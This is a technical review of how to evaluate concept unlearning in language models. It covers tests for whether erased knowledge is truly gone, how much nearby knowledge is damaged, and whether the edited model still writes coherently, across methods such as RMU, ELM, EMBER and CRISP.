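The comparison between formats somewhat exaggerates the difference. With four options, a model that has forgotten everything still gives the correct letter a probability of about 25%, so complete forgetting can't lower that probability by more than about 75%. If the original model gave the correct letter a probability of 50%, the largest possible drop is 50%. Gradient ascent's 20% drop would then be two-fifths of the maximum, and rejection tuning's 5% drop only a tenth.

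Ye and colleagues built ORT, a benchmark that covers the same 200 people. It adds a fourth type of question, which leads the model to spell the answer with different tokens from those in the training text. An evaluator testing a single concept can use this approach by asking for each fact in at least one form that the erasure method never trained on.

All these questions still name their subject. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) describes a person without the name and asks which of several other facts is true of the same person. To answer, the model has to work out who the person is and then recall something else about them. The facts come from Wikipedia, with names and pronouns replaced by "the subject". Early versions let models eliminate wrong options by gender or period, so in the final version every wrong option is a fact about someone of the same gender and within 25 years of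 the subject.

Removing the name from a question makes it harder to answer, even for a model from which nothing has been erased. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 74.5% to 62.0% on the best-known people in technology, and GPT-5.4's fell from 77.6% to 56.9% on little-known actors. Evaluators therefore need to measure a separate baseline for questions without names, or they will mistake this added difficulty for erasure.

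Maharjan and Liu then used three methods to make two models unlearn Elon Musk, and tested them on questions that didn't name him and that the original models had answered correctly. Qwen3-8B still answered 58% to 69% of them correctly. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Musk's name appeared in that reasoning about nine times out of ten. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered only 35% to 40% correctly, but it had also lost about half or more of its correct answers about other people.

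They conclude that unlearning creates an illusion of forgetting, but their results support this less firmly for some methods than for others. They measured direct recall by how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. On Qwen, this score was 0.311 before unlearning and fell only to 0.272 and 0.282 for two of the three methods. Those two models hadn't clearly forgotten Musk when asked about him by name, so it is unsurprising that they also recognized him from a description.

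NPO is the better case. It cut the direct score to 0.112, but the model still answered 64.9% of the unnamed questions. It also answered only 75.8% of the questions about other people. Both percentages started at 100%, so most of the drop on Musk may be general damage, and the erasure specific to Musk looks slight.

Maharjan and Liu also used NPO to unlearn facts about people from three fields. After unlearning, Qwen named the famous people in its reasoning in 74% to 92% of cases. It never named the obscure ones but still answered 60% to 90% of the questions about them, which Maharjan and Liu attribute to direct links between the facts. The benchmark has only about eight to eleven questions per obscure person, so a few more questions could easily change these percentages.

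The design is still worth copying, especially for methods that depend on particular words. EMBER changes at most 86 token vectors on Gemma and 174 on Llama. A question about a boy with a lightning-shaped scar who lives in a cupboard under the stairs may contain none of those tokens. If the model does much better on questions that describe the subject than on questions that name it, relative to the baseline for each, the erasure has blocked the name but left much of the knowledge.

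### Looking inside the model

Some evaluators look for the knowledge in the model's activations instead of its answers. They train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct answer from the activations at one layer. If the probe does better than chance on questions it wasn't trained on, the information is still present at that layer, even if the model never uses it.

Gandikota and colleagues trained probes at layers throughout Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, using the biology and computer security questions from WMDP. After erasure with either ELM or RMU, the probes did little better than chance at every layer. After RepNoise, which adds noise to the activations for harmful text, the probes could still recover some answers, mainly about computer security.

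A successful probe is good evidence that an erasure is incomplete, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. A probe detects only information that a linear classifier can read in the activations these questions produce. Gandikota and colleagues found that RMU leaves activations for the erased subject abnormally large or small at every layer, whereas after ELM they return to normal in the middle layers. A probe may therefore fail on RMU's disturbed activations while the weights still hold the facts. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues retrained Llama after RMU on text that omitted the answers, the model regained 93% of its baseline accuracy.

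Parametric tests examine the model's weights directly. The best-known is ConceptVectors, a benchmark that Hong, Yu and colleagues published in 2025. It uses individual vectors in the MLP layers that seem to encode a concept. Researchers can identify such a vector by multiplying it by the matrix that produces the model's next-word scores. If the highest-scoring words are "Hogwarts", "Voldemort" and "Dumbledore", the vector probably encodes Harry Potter. After erasure, they check whether the vector has changed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite this work as evidence that fine-tuning often leaves the knowledge in place.

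An unchanged vector is a warning sign that the knowledge may remain, and questioning the model can't detect that sign. But a changed vector is weak evidence that the erasure worked, particularly for methods that search the weights in the same way as the test. PISCES finds its features by the same multiplication and edits the MLP vectors that contain them, so it should do well on such a test almost by design. After PISCES was applied, Gemma still chose the correct option 60.5% of the time. Parametric tests also miss whatever the model stores elsewhere, such as in its token vectors.

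### What score to aim for

Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat zero accuracy on open-ended questions as the ideal, and Suslik and colleagues aim for 25% on multiple choice. Both targets approximate the score of a model that never learned about the concept, but such a model may score differently. It could still guess a common name like James on an open-ended question, or rule out weak wrong options on a multiple-choice one. Pushing an erased model below the score of a model that never learned the concept means damaging its general knowledge or teaching it to avoid the right answers.

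For dangerous biology, researchers can directly measure how an ignorant model scores. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares models trained from scratch on data filtered to remove such material with a model trained on unfiltered data. It tests them on a multiple-choice version of WMDP's biology questions meant to resist shortcuts, and on a cloze version, in which the model completes a statement. The difference in scores between the filtered and unfiltered models shows how much of the score depends on the removed texts. The filtered models are an imperfect reference, because a filter can miss relevant texts or remove harmless ones.

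Evaluators are unlikely to train a model from scratch just to measure how one that never learned about golf would score. For recent subjects, they can use an older model instead. A model whose training data ends before 2020 can't have read about COVID-19, so its score on questions about the disease shows how many it can guess, although an older model may also be worse at guessing. For other subjects, evaluators can show a model only the answer options and measure how often it picks the right one. This works even with a model that knows the concept, as long as the options alone don't reveal the question.

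Fifty questions can't show that a model has exactly reached a target score. On 50 four-option questions, a model that only guesses will score between about 13% and 37% in 95% of tests. A model that knows 16% of the answers and guesses the rest would average 37%, so 50 questions on one concept can't reliably distinguish the two models. On open-ended questions, 0 correct out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Averaging over 18 concepts raises the total to 900 questions, which narrows the range for guessing to between about 22% and 28%.

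### Ignorance, refusal, gibberish and avoidance

A model can score low because it doesn't know the right answer, refuses to give it, avoids it or can't write coherently. Only the replies can distinguish these cases, so the evaluator should sort the wrong replies by type before calling the knowledge erased.

Many replies fall between these types. After Harry Potter was erased from Gemma with SNMF and EMBER, the model replied to a question about the main character with a request for context. Gandikota and colleagues print an ELM model's answer to a question about virus genomes. It starts with a bad guess, "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant", and then describes the topic as too dangerous to pursue. To learn how a given model responds when it lacks knowledge, the evaluator can ask the original version about a novel that doesn't exist. If the erased model responds to questions about Harry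 Potter in the same way, its replies at least resemble real ignorance.

Refusals hide knowledge most easily in open-ended tests, because the judge marks "I can't help with that" as incorrect. In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can compare the probabilities the model gives to the four letters, even if the model would have refused to answer. Fan and colleagues found that methods which train a model to reject questions did worse than the others at erasure when tested with multiple choice, as one would expect if the refusals hide some remaining knowledge.

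A model that produces gibberish can also score at chance, so the test needs a control. When Gandikota and colleagues trained ELM without the part that protects other knowledge, accuracy fell to 24.3% on the biology questions, which is chance level, and to 23.6% on MMLU. The biology score alone would have looked like perfect erasure, but the model had lost the ability to answer questions on any subject. A few dozen questions on an unrelated subject, in exactly the same format, will reveal this problem. The logits of the four answer letters also help. If all four are far below those of other tokens, as they are after NPO, the model isn't really choosing between the options.

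Avoidance is harder to detect, because a model that avoids the correct answer can still score close to chance. Some methods may encourage this. Ye and colleagues propose redirecting the model from one subject to another, so that it answers questions about Stephen King with facts about Donald Trump. Such a model may consistently reject the correct option. Across all 18 concepts, Llama scored 22.2% on multiple choice after RMU with EMBER, which is only just within the range expected from guessing.

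A more sensitive check is to rank the four options by the probability the model gives them. If the knowledge is gone, the correct option should rank last about a quarter of the time. If it ranks last much more often, the model is still distinguishing the correct option from the others and giving it a low probability. Among the questions the model gets wrong, the correct option should rank second about a third of the time. A much higher figure means the erasure has only moved the correct option from first place to second.

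## Testing what else was lost (specificity)

Most evaluations test specificity both broadly and narrowly. The broad test is almost always MMLU, whose questions cover 57 subjects from abstract algebra to world religions. The narrow test, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues added to make the evaluation stricter, uses questions from domains similar to that of the erased concept. It matters because a method that barely lowers a model's MMLU score can still eliminate about half of its correct answers in those similar domains.

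### Why a general exam hides local damage

An erasure method is most likely to damage knowledge close to its target, and few MMLU questions test that knowledge. Suppose an erasure reduces Gemma to guessing on two of the 57 subjects and leaves the other 55 untouched. If all subjects have the same number of questions and the same baseline, the total falls only from 54.2% to 53.2%. Suslik and colleagues used 1,000 MMLU questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about three points either way, so a one-point drop would go unnoticed. When the target is golf or Harry Potter, MMLU has no section on a closely related subject.

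Their results for RMU on Gemma, averaged over 18 concepts, show how far the two layers can differ. MMLU accuracy fell from 54.2% to 50.3%, which sounds tolerable. On similar-domain questions, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 72.4% in the multiple-choice format and from 81.9% to 46.0% in the open-ended one. The formulas used for efficacy put the three falls on the same scale:

- MMLU: (50.3 − 25) / (54.2 − 25) = 87% kept
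- Similar-domain, multiple-choice: (72.4 − 25) / (89.2 − 25) = 74% kept
- Similar-domain, open-ended: 46.0 / 81.9 = 56% kept

The same calculation for other methods gives the following shares of Gemma's baseline.

| Method | MMLU | Similar-domain, multiple-choice | Similar-domain, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 87% | 74% | 56% |
| CRISP | 95% | 71% | 51% |
| SNMF | 80% | 70% | 59% |
| EMBER | 98% | 96% | 94% |
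| RMU with EMBER | 92% | 87% | 78% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 97% | 89% | 84% |

CRISP reduced MMLU performance much less than SNMF did, but the two were about equally harmful on neighbouring subjects. EMBER alone did the least damage but also erased the least, leaving Gemma with about half of its knowledge of the concepts, as measured by multiple-choice questions.

Part of the gap between the MMLU column and the last column comes from the question format. MMLU is multiple-choice, so the fair comparison between distant and nearby subjects for RMU is 87% against 74%. The further drop to 56% might be damage to nearby subjects that only written answers reveal, or RMU might make written answers worse on every subject. An evaluator can find out by also asking open-ended factual questions about distant subjects, which neither group did.

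The same caution applies to ELM. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that it left Gemma with 89.3% of its MMLU accuracy but only 53.9% of its similar-domain accuracy. Their similar-domain questions were all open-ended, and they didn't correct the MMLU figure for guessing. If Gemma's MMLU baseline was again about 54%, the corrected figure is roughly 80%, which makes the gap smaller but still large. On Llama, ELM kept 98.2% of MMLU accuracy and 71.1% of similar-domain accuracy, so the MMLU score alone would have made the erasure look almost harmless. PISCES kept 97.2% of MMLU accuracy and 84.1% of similar-domain accuracy on Gemma, whereas MEMIT greatly reduced even MMLU accuracy.

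As with CRISP, tuning RMU on multiple-choice questions lowers the model's accuracy on open-ended questions about similar subjects more than tuning it on open-ended questions does. In the eight-concept comparison by Suslik and colleagues, Gemma kept 45% of that accuracy after multiple-choice tuning and 68% after open-ended tuning.

How much erasure damages similar subjects depends on the method. When the researchers added EMBER to RMU, Gemma's multiple-choice accuracy on the erased concepts fell further, from 43.4% to 29.9%, while its accuracy on similar subjects rose from 72.4% to 80.8%. They suspect that methods that don't edit the token vectors have to edit the rest of the model more aggressively to compensate. The open-ended results are less clear because accuracy rose both on similar subjects, from 46.0% to 63.8%, and on the erased concepts, from 7.3% to 12.0%. Some of the recovery on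 similar subjects therefore probably comes from a gentler edit overall.

### Choosing neighbours at graded distances

To get questions about similar concepts, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a prompt that asked for questions from the same general domain and said that the similarity need not be exact. For football (soccer), it suggested basketball and baseball. The resulting questions vary in how closely they relate to the target concept. When the target is the Republic of Ireland, a question about the capital of France is a weak test, because an erasure could ruin the model's knowledge of Northern Ireland without affecting its knowledge of Paris.

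After erasing biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, Gandikota and colleagues separately examined the MMLU subjects closest to those two fields. Both ELM and RMU lowered accuracy slightly on these subjects, ELM by less. On MMLU as a whole, however, RMU scored 57.5% and ELM 56.6%, against 58.5% for the original model. The differences are small, but they show that the choice of questions can decide which method looks more precise. Gandikota and colleagues also acknowledge that ELM weakens knowledge of adjacent concepts and that the effects may spread where concepts are closely connected.

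An evaluator can extend this idea by writing questions at several distances and scoring each group separately. For two of the concepts, the groups might look like this:

| Distance | Harry Potter | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Touches the concept | The actors' other films, J. K. Rowling's crime novels | Other coronaviruses, how mRNA vaccines work |
| Same field | *The Lord of the Rings*, Narnia | Influenza, rabies |
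| Wider field | Victorian novels, film history | Bacteria, the immune system |
| Unrelated | Chemistry, law | Music, geography |

If the model loses some of the first group but keeps nearly everything in the other three, the erasure has spread slightly into closely related knowledge. If its score is low in the first two groups and rises slowly after that, the method has removed much more knowledge than the concept covers. A low score in all four groups suggests general damage. The groups should all use the same formats, so that differences between their scores reflect only distance from the concept.

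The groups of questions should also be about equally difficult. Before erasure, Gemma answered 81.9% of the open-ended similar-domain questions but only 52.3% of those about the concepts. This is probably because the question writer had a Wikipedia article for the questions about each concept, but only the concept's name for the similar-domain questions, and so chose famous facts. The answer to one of these questions is Gandalf, for example. A model may still know such facts after losing more obscure ones, in which case the published scores understate the damage. Basing the questions about *The Lord of the Rings* on its own Wikipedia article would make the test harder and fairer.

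Some MMLU questions may be about the erased concept. Suslik and colleagues erased 18 concepts, including World War II, Nazism and ancient Rome, and MMLU includes history questions. After World War II is erased, wrong answers to questions about the war are the intended result, so those questions don't belong in the specificity score. They are too few to change the total much, but they matter when the evaluator scores history separately.

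With only 50 questions at each distance, it also helps to compare the two models question by question. Suppose the original model answers 45 correctly and the erased model 39. If we compare only the total scores, 90% and 78%, the difference could easily be luck. The evidence of a real loss is stronger if the erased model missed six questions that the original answered correctly and gained none. If losses and gains were equally likely, all six changes would go in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

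### Facts that belong to two subjects

Sorting questions by distance doesn't help when a single question involves both knowledge to erase and knowledge to keep. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has unlearned how to make biological weapons and is asked whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. Botox is made from botulinum toxin, a potential weapon, so it isn't clear whether the model should still know the answer.

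The BLUR benchmark tests what happens when forgotten and retained content appear together. In its simplest form, a prompt joins two unrelated questions, such as what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised and what Iorek Byrnison's kingdom is called in *His Dark Materials*, another fantasy series. A model that has forgotten only Harry Potter should still answer the question about Iorek. BLUR has 200 such pairs for Harry Potter and similar sets for three other unlearning benchmarks, including WMDP and RWKU, which covers 200 famous people.

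Each answer's score is its ROUGE-L recall, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the wording of the original model's reply to the retained question reappears, in the same order, in the unlearned model's reply. On Harry Potter, a model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 0.31 when asked the retained question alone and 0.14 when asked the joined pair. NPO's score fell from 0.30 to 0.15. The falls were proportionally larger on RWKU, where NPO went from 0.19 to 0.05, and on WMDP, where gradient ascent went from 0.23 to 0.06.

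Hu and colleagues conclude that popular unlearning methods retain knowledge poorly when a query mixes content to be forgotten with content to be kept. That may be true, but they don't report how the original model scores on the joined questions, which is the comparison needed to show it. The original model would also have to divide its reply between two topics, and might word its answer differently. In one of their printed examples, the original model starts with a prime number p when asked about Euler's theorem alone, but with a number n that is a product of primes when another question comes first. The two replies share little wording, although no unlearning has taken place.

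Evaluators who use joined questions should therefore put them to the original model as well. As a further control, they can join two retained questions, such as one about *His Dark Materials* and one about *The Lord of the Rings*. If the erased model does badly only when Harry Potter is in the pair, the concept's presence is causing the problem. Having a judge mark the retained half as right or wrong would also be better than counting shared words, a measure that Hu and colleagues themselves call far from perfect.

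Another part of BLUR gives firmer evidence by replacing one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with a term from the forgotten material. In an algebra question, for example, one of the numbers became "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme. This should make the question easier, if anything, because the new option is absurd. Accuracy changed by about one point or less, or improved slightly, for gradient ascent, NPO and another method, SCRUB. For RMU, it fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, a loss of nearly a third of the model's accuracy above chance. The model still had the knowledge to answer, but a single word from the erased field was enough to disrupt it. Ordinary MMLU scores don't reveal this weakness. The coherence test examines it further by putting a concept's words into unrelated prompts.

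Hu and colleagues also tested questions that can't be split into one part about the erased topic and another about something else. They had GPT-4o write 50 questions comparing Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*, such as how the Elder Wand and the One Ring each reflect the corrupting influence of power. A second model gave each reply two scores from 1 to 5, one for leaving out information about Harry Potter and one for giving correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. Most replies scored 5 for leaving out Harry Potter, but more than 80% scored below 3 for *The Lord of the Rings*. Hu and colleagues again don't report the original model's scores. It may not have scored well either, since the reply they print from it claims that the One Ring isn't a physical object.

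Hu and colleagues concede that the right answer to such a question is unclear. A workable standard is the answer of someone who has read Tolkien but never heard of Harry Potter. That person would explain what the Ring does to those who carry it and admit to not knowing the Elder Wand. This standard also settles many shared facts, because the model should keep whatever a person could know without knowing the erased concept. For example, it should keep the fact that Emma Watson has worked with the United Nations, but not that she played Hermione. The evaluator can score facts that remain disputed separately, leaving them out of both efficacy and specificity.

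### Harmful and harmless uses of one concept

The boundary between what to erase and what to keep has so far separated whole subjects, but Kale and Harris (2026) draw it within a subject in *ConceptGuard*. They argue that, for safety, unlearning should stop a model from helping with harmful uses of a concept and preserve its help with harmless ones. For instance, knowledge of computer security helps both people who steal data and people who protect it.

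Their benchmark has 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign examples covering 68 such concepts. They started with a public collection of harmful requests and GPT-3.5's replies. GPT-5 labelled each request with a concept that also has legitimate uses, and two graduate students merged the labels into broader groups. GPT-5 then wrote a benign counterpart to each example. One pair matches a request for a script that steals users' data with a question about how to protect users' data on a network. Kale and Harris left out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism.

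They fine-tuned four models on both the harmful and the benign replies in the pairs, then used four methods to make each model unlearn the harmful ones. GPT-5.4 gave replies to harmful requests a harm score and replies to benign requests a help score, both from 0 to 1. Contextual separation is the help score minus the harm score.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions, adjusted to make the harmful words less likely.

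| Model | Harm | Help | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on benign half and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

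Gradient ascent removed nearly all the harmful behaviour that fine-tuning had added, but also most of the useful behaviour. Of the four methods, RMU best balanced removing harmful behaviour with keeping useful behaviour, but its separation was half that of a model never trained on the harmful examples. RMU's separation rose with model size, from 0.26 to 0.37 to 0.53 across three Qwen-2.5 models ranging from 3 to 32 billion weights.

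Evaluations should report the separation score alongside its two parts, because a model that refuses everything and one that helps everybody both score about zero. Separation also varies by concept, and the pattern differs between models. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama.

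It's unclear how much the scores reveal about knowledge. Kale and Harris point out that different models wrote the harmful and benign texts, so a method could tell them apart by style. They also generated the test requests from the training replies, and they didn't tune the methods' settings for each model. The help score may partly measure how closely replies resemble the training texts. The original Llama scored only 0.26 on benign requests and gained more than 0.3 after training on GPT-5's replies, even though an ordinary chat model can already explain how to protect data on a network.

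### Erasing the whole concept or only its harmful uses

Gur-Arieh et al. and Suslik et al. aim to remove the whole concept. Kale and Harris reject that goal for concepts with legitimate uses and say that unlearning should not "eliminate a concept wholesale", so they would grade the same model differently from the other two groups.

One of the concepts Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased was guns. A model that no longer knows anything about guns but still answers questions about swords and archery would have excellent efficacy and specificity by their tests. It would still fail by Kale and Harris's standard, because it can't tell a parent how to store a gun safely. Its harm and help scores would both be close to zero, and so would its separation.

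Suppose another model explains the history of firearms, the law and safe storage, but gives no useful help to someone who wants to build an untraceable weapon. It might score 0.05 for harm and 0.65 for help, about as good as the best model in the Llama results. But it would answer most of the 50 questions about guns correctly, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues would conclude that the erasure had failed.

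The right standard depends partly on the purpose. The operator of a children's chatbot may want all knowledge of guns removed, while a company that sells a programming assistant needs its model to keep its knowledge of computer security. The question hardly applies to Harry Potter, because there is no harmful use to separate from the others.

More fundamentally, harmful and harmless uses are hard to separate because they often depend on the same facts. Both a fraudster and someone trying to recognise a fraudulent email need to know how such emails deceive people. If the model keeps that knowledge, the fraudster can ask for it in a harmless-sounding way. A model can therefore achieve high separation by detecting bad intentions without losing any knowledge, which Xu and colleagues would call behavioural suppression. The refusal-trained Llama model fits this description. It had higher separation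 than any of the unlearned models, although it was only trained to decline harmful requests. Kale and Harris acknowledge that this comparison doesn't test whether the capability is gone.

Their goal makes more sense as erasure when the harmful use depends on facts with little other value, such as working code for a particular attack. An evaluator can then define those facts as the concept and write the efficacy questions about them alone. Questions about the rest of computer security become the nearest similar-domain group, on which the model should keep its score. This reconciles the two standards, but only in subjects where someone can list the dangerous facts separately from the useful ones.

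## Testing whether the model still writes sensible text (coherence)

Researchers use "coherence" for two tests. In one, the evaluator gives the model everyday tasks unrelated to the erased concept and checks that it still follows instructions and writes well. In the other, the evaluator asks about the erased concept and checks that the reply is readable. A model that passes the first test can still fail the second.

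### Everyday tasks

Gur-Arieh and colleagues and Suslik and colleagues both test coherence with tasks from AlpacaEval. The procedure in the PISCES paper comes from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues for comparing ways to steer what a model writes:

1. Draw 50 tasks at random from AlpacaEval.
2. Give each task to the erased model and let it write up to 200 tokens.
3. Have a judge model grade each reply for how well it follows the instruction and how coherent it is.
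4. Divide the result by the original model's score.

Suslik and colleagues used 150 tasks in their final test and averaged the grades for instruction-following and fluency, with 2 as the top grade. Neither group reports comparing these grades with human grades.

The test detects badly damaged models. On Gemma, MEMIT kept only 49.5% of the original score and AlphaEdit 76.1%, whereas RMU, ELM and PISCES all kept about 99%. The test is much less useful for ranking milder methods, because the original models already score close to the maximum. In the main comparison by Suslik and colleagues, the original Gemma averaged 1.95, and every erased version scored between 1.94 and 1.97. SNMF scored 1.96, although it reduced the model's above-chance MMLU accuracy by about a fifth.

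PISCES was the exception, scoring 1.83 on Gemma and 1.66 on Llama in a separate comparison on eight concepts, where the original scored 1.96. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had earlier found that it kept 99.3% of Llama's score. The settings probably explain much of the difference, because Suslik and colleagues had tuned PISCES on multiple-choice questions, which favours harsher edits. With settings tuned on open-ended questions, it scored 2.0 on Gemma and 1.9 on Llama. Evaluators should therefore measure coherence on the same edited model that produced the efficacy score.

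### Questions about the erased concept

None of the AlpacaEval results show how the model writes when someone brings up the erased subject. Gandikota and colleagues test this with reverse perplexity:

1. Give the erased model questions about the erased subject, taken from WMDP.
2. Let it write freely for up to 500 tokens.
3. Pass the text to a second, unedited model, Llama-3.1-8B, and record the probability it gives to each token in turn.
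4. Calculate the perplexity from those probabilities.

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the second model assigns to token tᵢ given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 6 means the second model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens. Random gibberish is hard to predict, so its perplexity is high. The second model is needed because a damaged model might assign high probability to its own gibberish.

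Tests that use general conversation and tests that use questions about the erased subjects can give opposite results. RMU kept 99.4% of Gemma's score on AlpacaEval, which uses general conversation, and this suggests that it leaves the model's writing intact. Gandikota and colleagues tested a Zephyr-7B model that RMU's inventors had treated with the method and published. Its score on MT-Bench, which also uses general conversation, fell only from 7.3 to 7.2, but its reverse perplexity on questions about the erased subjects rose from 6.0 to 24.8.

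The Zephyr figures are better evidence of disagreement because both come from the same erased model. They are also easy to reconcile, since RMU is designed to disturb the model on text like the forget set, and a conversation about healthy living doesn't resemble that text. When RMU damaged Mistral-7B as a whole, both tests detected it, with MT-Bench falling from 3.2 to 1.0 and reverse perplexity rising from 10.5 to 29.9.

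Gandikota and colleagues also removed or changed parts of ELM's training to see what each part does. The training combines an erase term, a retain term to preserve other knowledge, and a fluency term for replies about the erased subject. In the "random" versions, they replaced the erase term's targets with random values, or replaced the fluency term's text with random Wikipedia text. All the models are versions of Zephyr-7B.

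| Version | WMDP biology | MMLU | MT-Bench | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | 58.5% | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Full ELM | 29.7% | 56.6% | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| No fluency term | 27.6% | 55.7% | 6.6 | 29.8 |
| No retain term | 24.3% | 23.6% | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| No erase term | 64.8% | 58.0% | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| Random erase targets | 57.9% | 57.8% | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| Random fluency text | 29.8% | 56.6% | 6.6 | 13.1 |
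| Both random | 51.3% | 58.4% | 6.7 | 9.5 |

Without the fluency term, the model writes gibberish about the erased subjects, and its reverse perplexity nearly triples to 29.8. Its MT-Bench score falls by only half a point, so an evaluator who relied on MT-Bench would see little reason to include the term. Without the retain term, the model can hardly hold a conversation, but its reverse perplexity is better, at 22.0. Reverse perplexity alone would therefore wrongly rank it above the model without the fluency term, which is still usable for most purposes.

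The fluency term, which trains the model to keep its replies readable after erasure, matters less in larger models. Without it, reverse perplexity rose only from 4.8 to 5.1 on Qwen2.5-32B and fell from 4.8 to 4.3 on Llama3-70B.

### When low reverse perplexity is misleading

Reverse perplexity measures how predictable text is, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the text is more fluent. The version of ELM without the erase term scored 2.7, compared with 6.0 for the original Zephyr model, but the training is unlikely to have made Zephyr twice as fluent. The fluency term includes a stock reply that calls the subject harmful and proposes a more enjoyable one. The model may have learned to write replies in this form, which are easy to predict.

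Gandikota and colleagues print replies to a question about virus genomes. The version with both random changes repeated the non-word "crefactor" with rising numbers, but it scored 9.5, better than full ELM's 11.0. The version with random fluency text gave an irrelevant but grammatical reply, declining to discuss abortion, and scored 13.1, worse than both. These are single examples, and the scores are averages over many replies, but the examples show that the measure doesn't reliably separate readable text from nonsense.

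The results for Llama3-8B raise the same doubt:

| Llama3-8B | MMLU | MT-Bench | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.1% | 5.6 | 9.1 |
| RMU | 40.1% | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| RepNoise | 54.2% | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| ELM | 57.2% | 4.8 | 4.5 |

RMU did by far the most damage to the model's general knowledge and conversation, but it had the best reverse perplexity, less than half the original model's.

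Repetition could produce such a score. Suppose a model writes 250 tokens of clumsy text with a perplexity of 16, then repeats one sentence for another 250 tokens. The second model soon predicts each repeated token almost perfectly, so the perplexity of this half is about 1.05. Because the halves are equally long, the perplexity of the whole text is the geometric mean of the two, √(16 × 1.05), or about 4.1. The text scores far better than the original model's 9.1, although its first half is worse and its second half is useless.

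RMU makes other models produce repetitive text. For example, Suslik and colleagues print a reply from Gemma, after RMU had erased Harry Potter, that repeats the question of whether the user means J. K. Rowling. Gandikota and colleagues don't print any RMU replies from Llama3-8B, so repetition is a likely but unproven explanation for the 4.1.

Bland text could also lower perplexity. Llama3-8B is a base model, trained to continue web text but not to chat, so its replies can take many forms and are harder to predict. The chat version, Llama3-8B-Instruct, scores 3.6 before any erasure. An edit that pushed the base model towards short, conventional sentences would lower its perplexity without causing loops. A good answer full of virology terms may also score worse than an empty one in common words.

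These problems weaken the claim that ELM writes more fluently than its rivals. Gandikota and colleagues base it on reverse perplexity, and their results on Zephyr and Mistral support it. But on Llama3-8B-Instruct, ELM scored 7.4, compared with 3.0 for RMU and 3.5 for RepNoise. If lower is better, ELM wrote less fluently than both. If scores below the original model's 3.6 are suspicious, reverse perplexity can't be used to tell which method writes best.

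An evaluator can still use reverse perplexity as a warning sign. The target should be the original model's score on the same prompts, and a large change in either direction is a reason to read the replies. Counting repeated phrases will find most loops. For example, the evaluator can compare the share of four-word sequences that occur more than once in a reply with the share in the original model's replies.

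### Grading text about the concept

A judge model can detect repetitive text that gets a good perplexity score. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) used AxBench-style grading on text about the erased subject. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write 100 unfinished sentences for biosecurity and 100 for cybersecurity, such as one on how antiviral medications work. Each model continued every sentence for up to 50 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. Claude Sonnet 4 then gave each continuation two grades from 0 to 2. The fluency grade measures grammar and readability, with a 0 for incomprehensible or repetitive text. The concept grade measures how clearly the subject appears, regardless of grammar or logic.

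| Model and subject | Score | Original | ELM | RMU | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biosecurity | Fluency | 1.24 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| | Concept | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B, biosecurity | Fluency | 1.07 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| | Concept | 1.78 | 1.20 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | Fluency | 1.27 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| | Concept | 1.43 | 1.40 | 1.23 | 1.49 |
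| Gemma-2-2B, cybersecurity | Fluency | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| | Concept | 1.46 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.28 |

Even the original models score only a little over 1 for fluency, because they are base models and always choosing the most probable token encourages loops. The scores are therefore meaningful only relative to the original models' scores. On biosecurity, CRISP kept 62% of Llama's fluency and 86% of Gemma's, while RMU kept 45% and 71%, and ELM kept 20% and 13%. With 100 prompts, small gaps such as the one between CRISP's 0.81 and ELM's 0.76 on Gemma's cybersecurity text could be due to chance.

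ELM's low scores are surprising, because its training includes a term meant to keep such text fluent, and it had the best reverse perplexity of the three erasure methods on Zephyr. When given a sentence about viral replication to continue, Llama edited with ELM produced "blah blah blah", followed by repeated statements that it would talk about something else. A judge marks such text down, but it would be easy for a second model to predict, which partly explains the conflict. Ashuach and colleagues also chose the settings for all three methods by forgetting, retained accuracy and MMLU, not fluency, so a gentler setting of ELM might have produced better text.

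The CRISP paper also reports results for erasing Harry Potter, where its own method didn't always produce the more fluent text. On Llama, RMU scored 0.82 for fluency and CRISP 0.64, compared with 0.90 for the original model. On Gemma, CRISP scored 0.68 and RMU 0.42.

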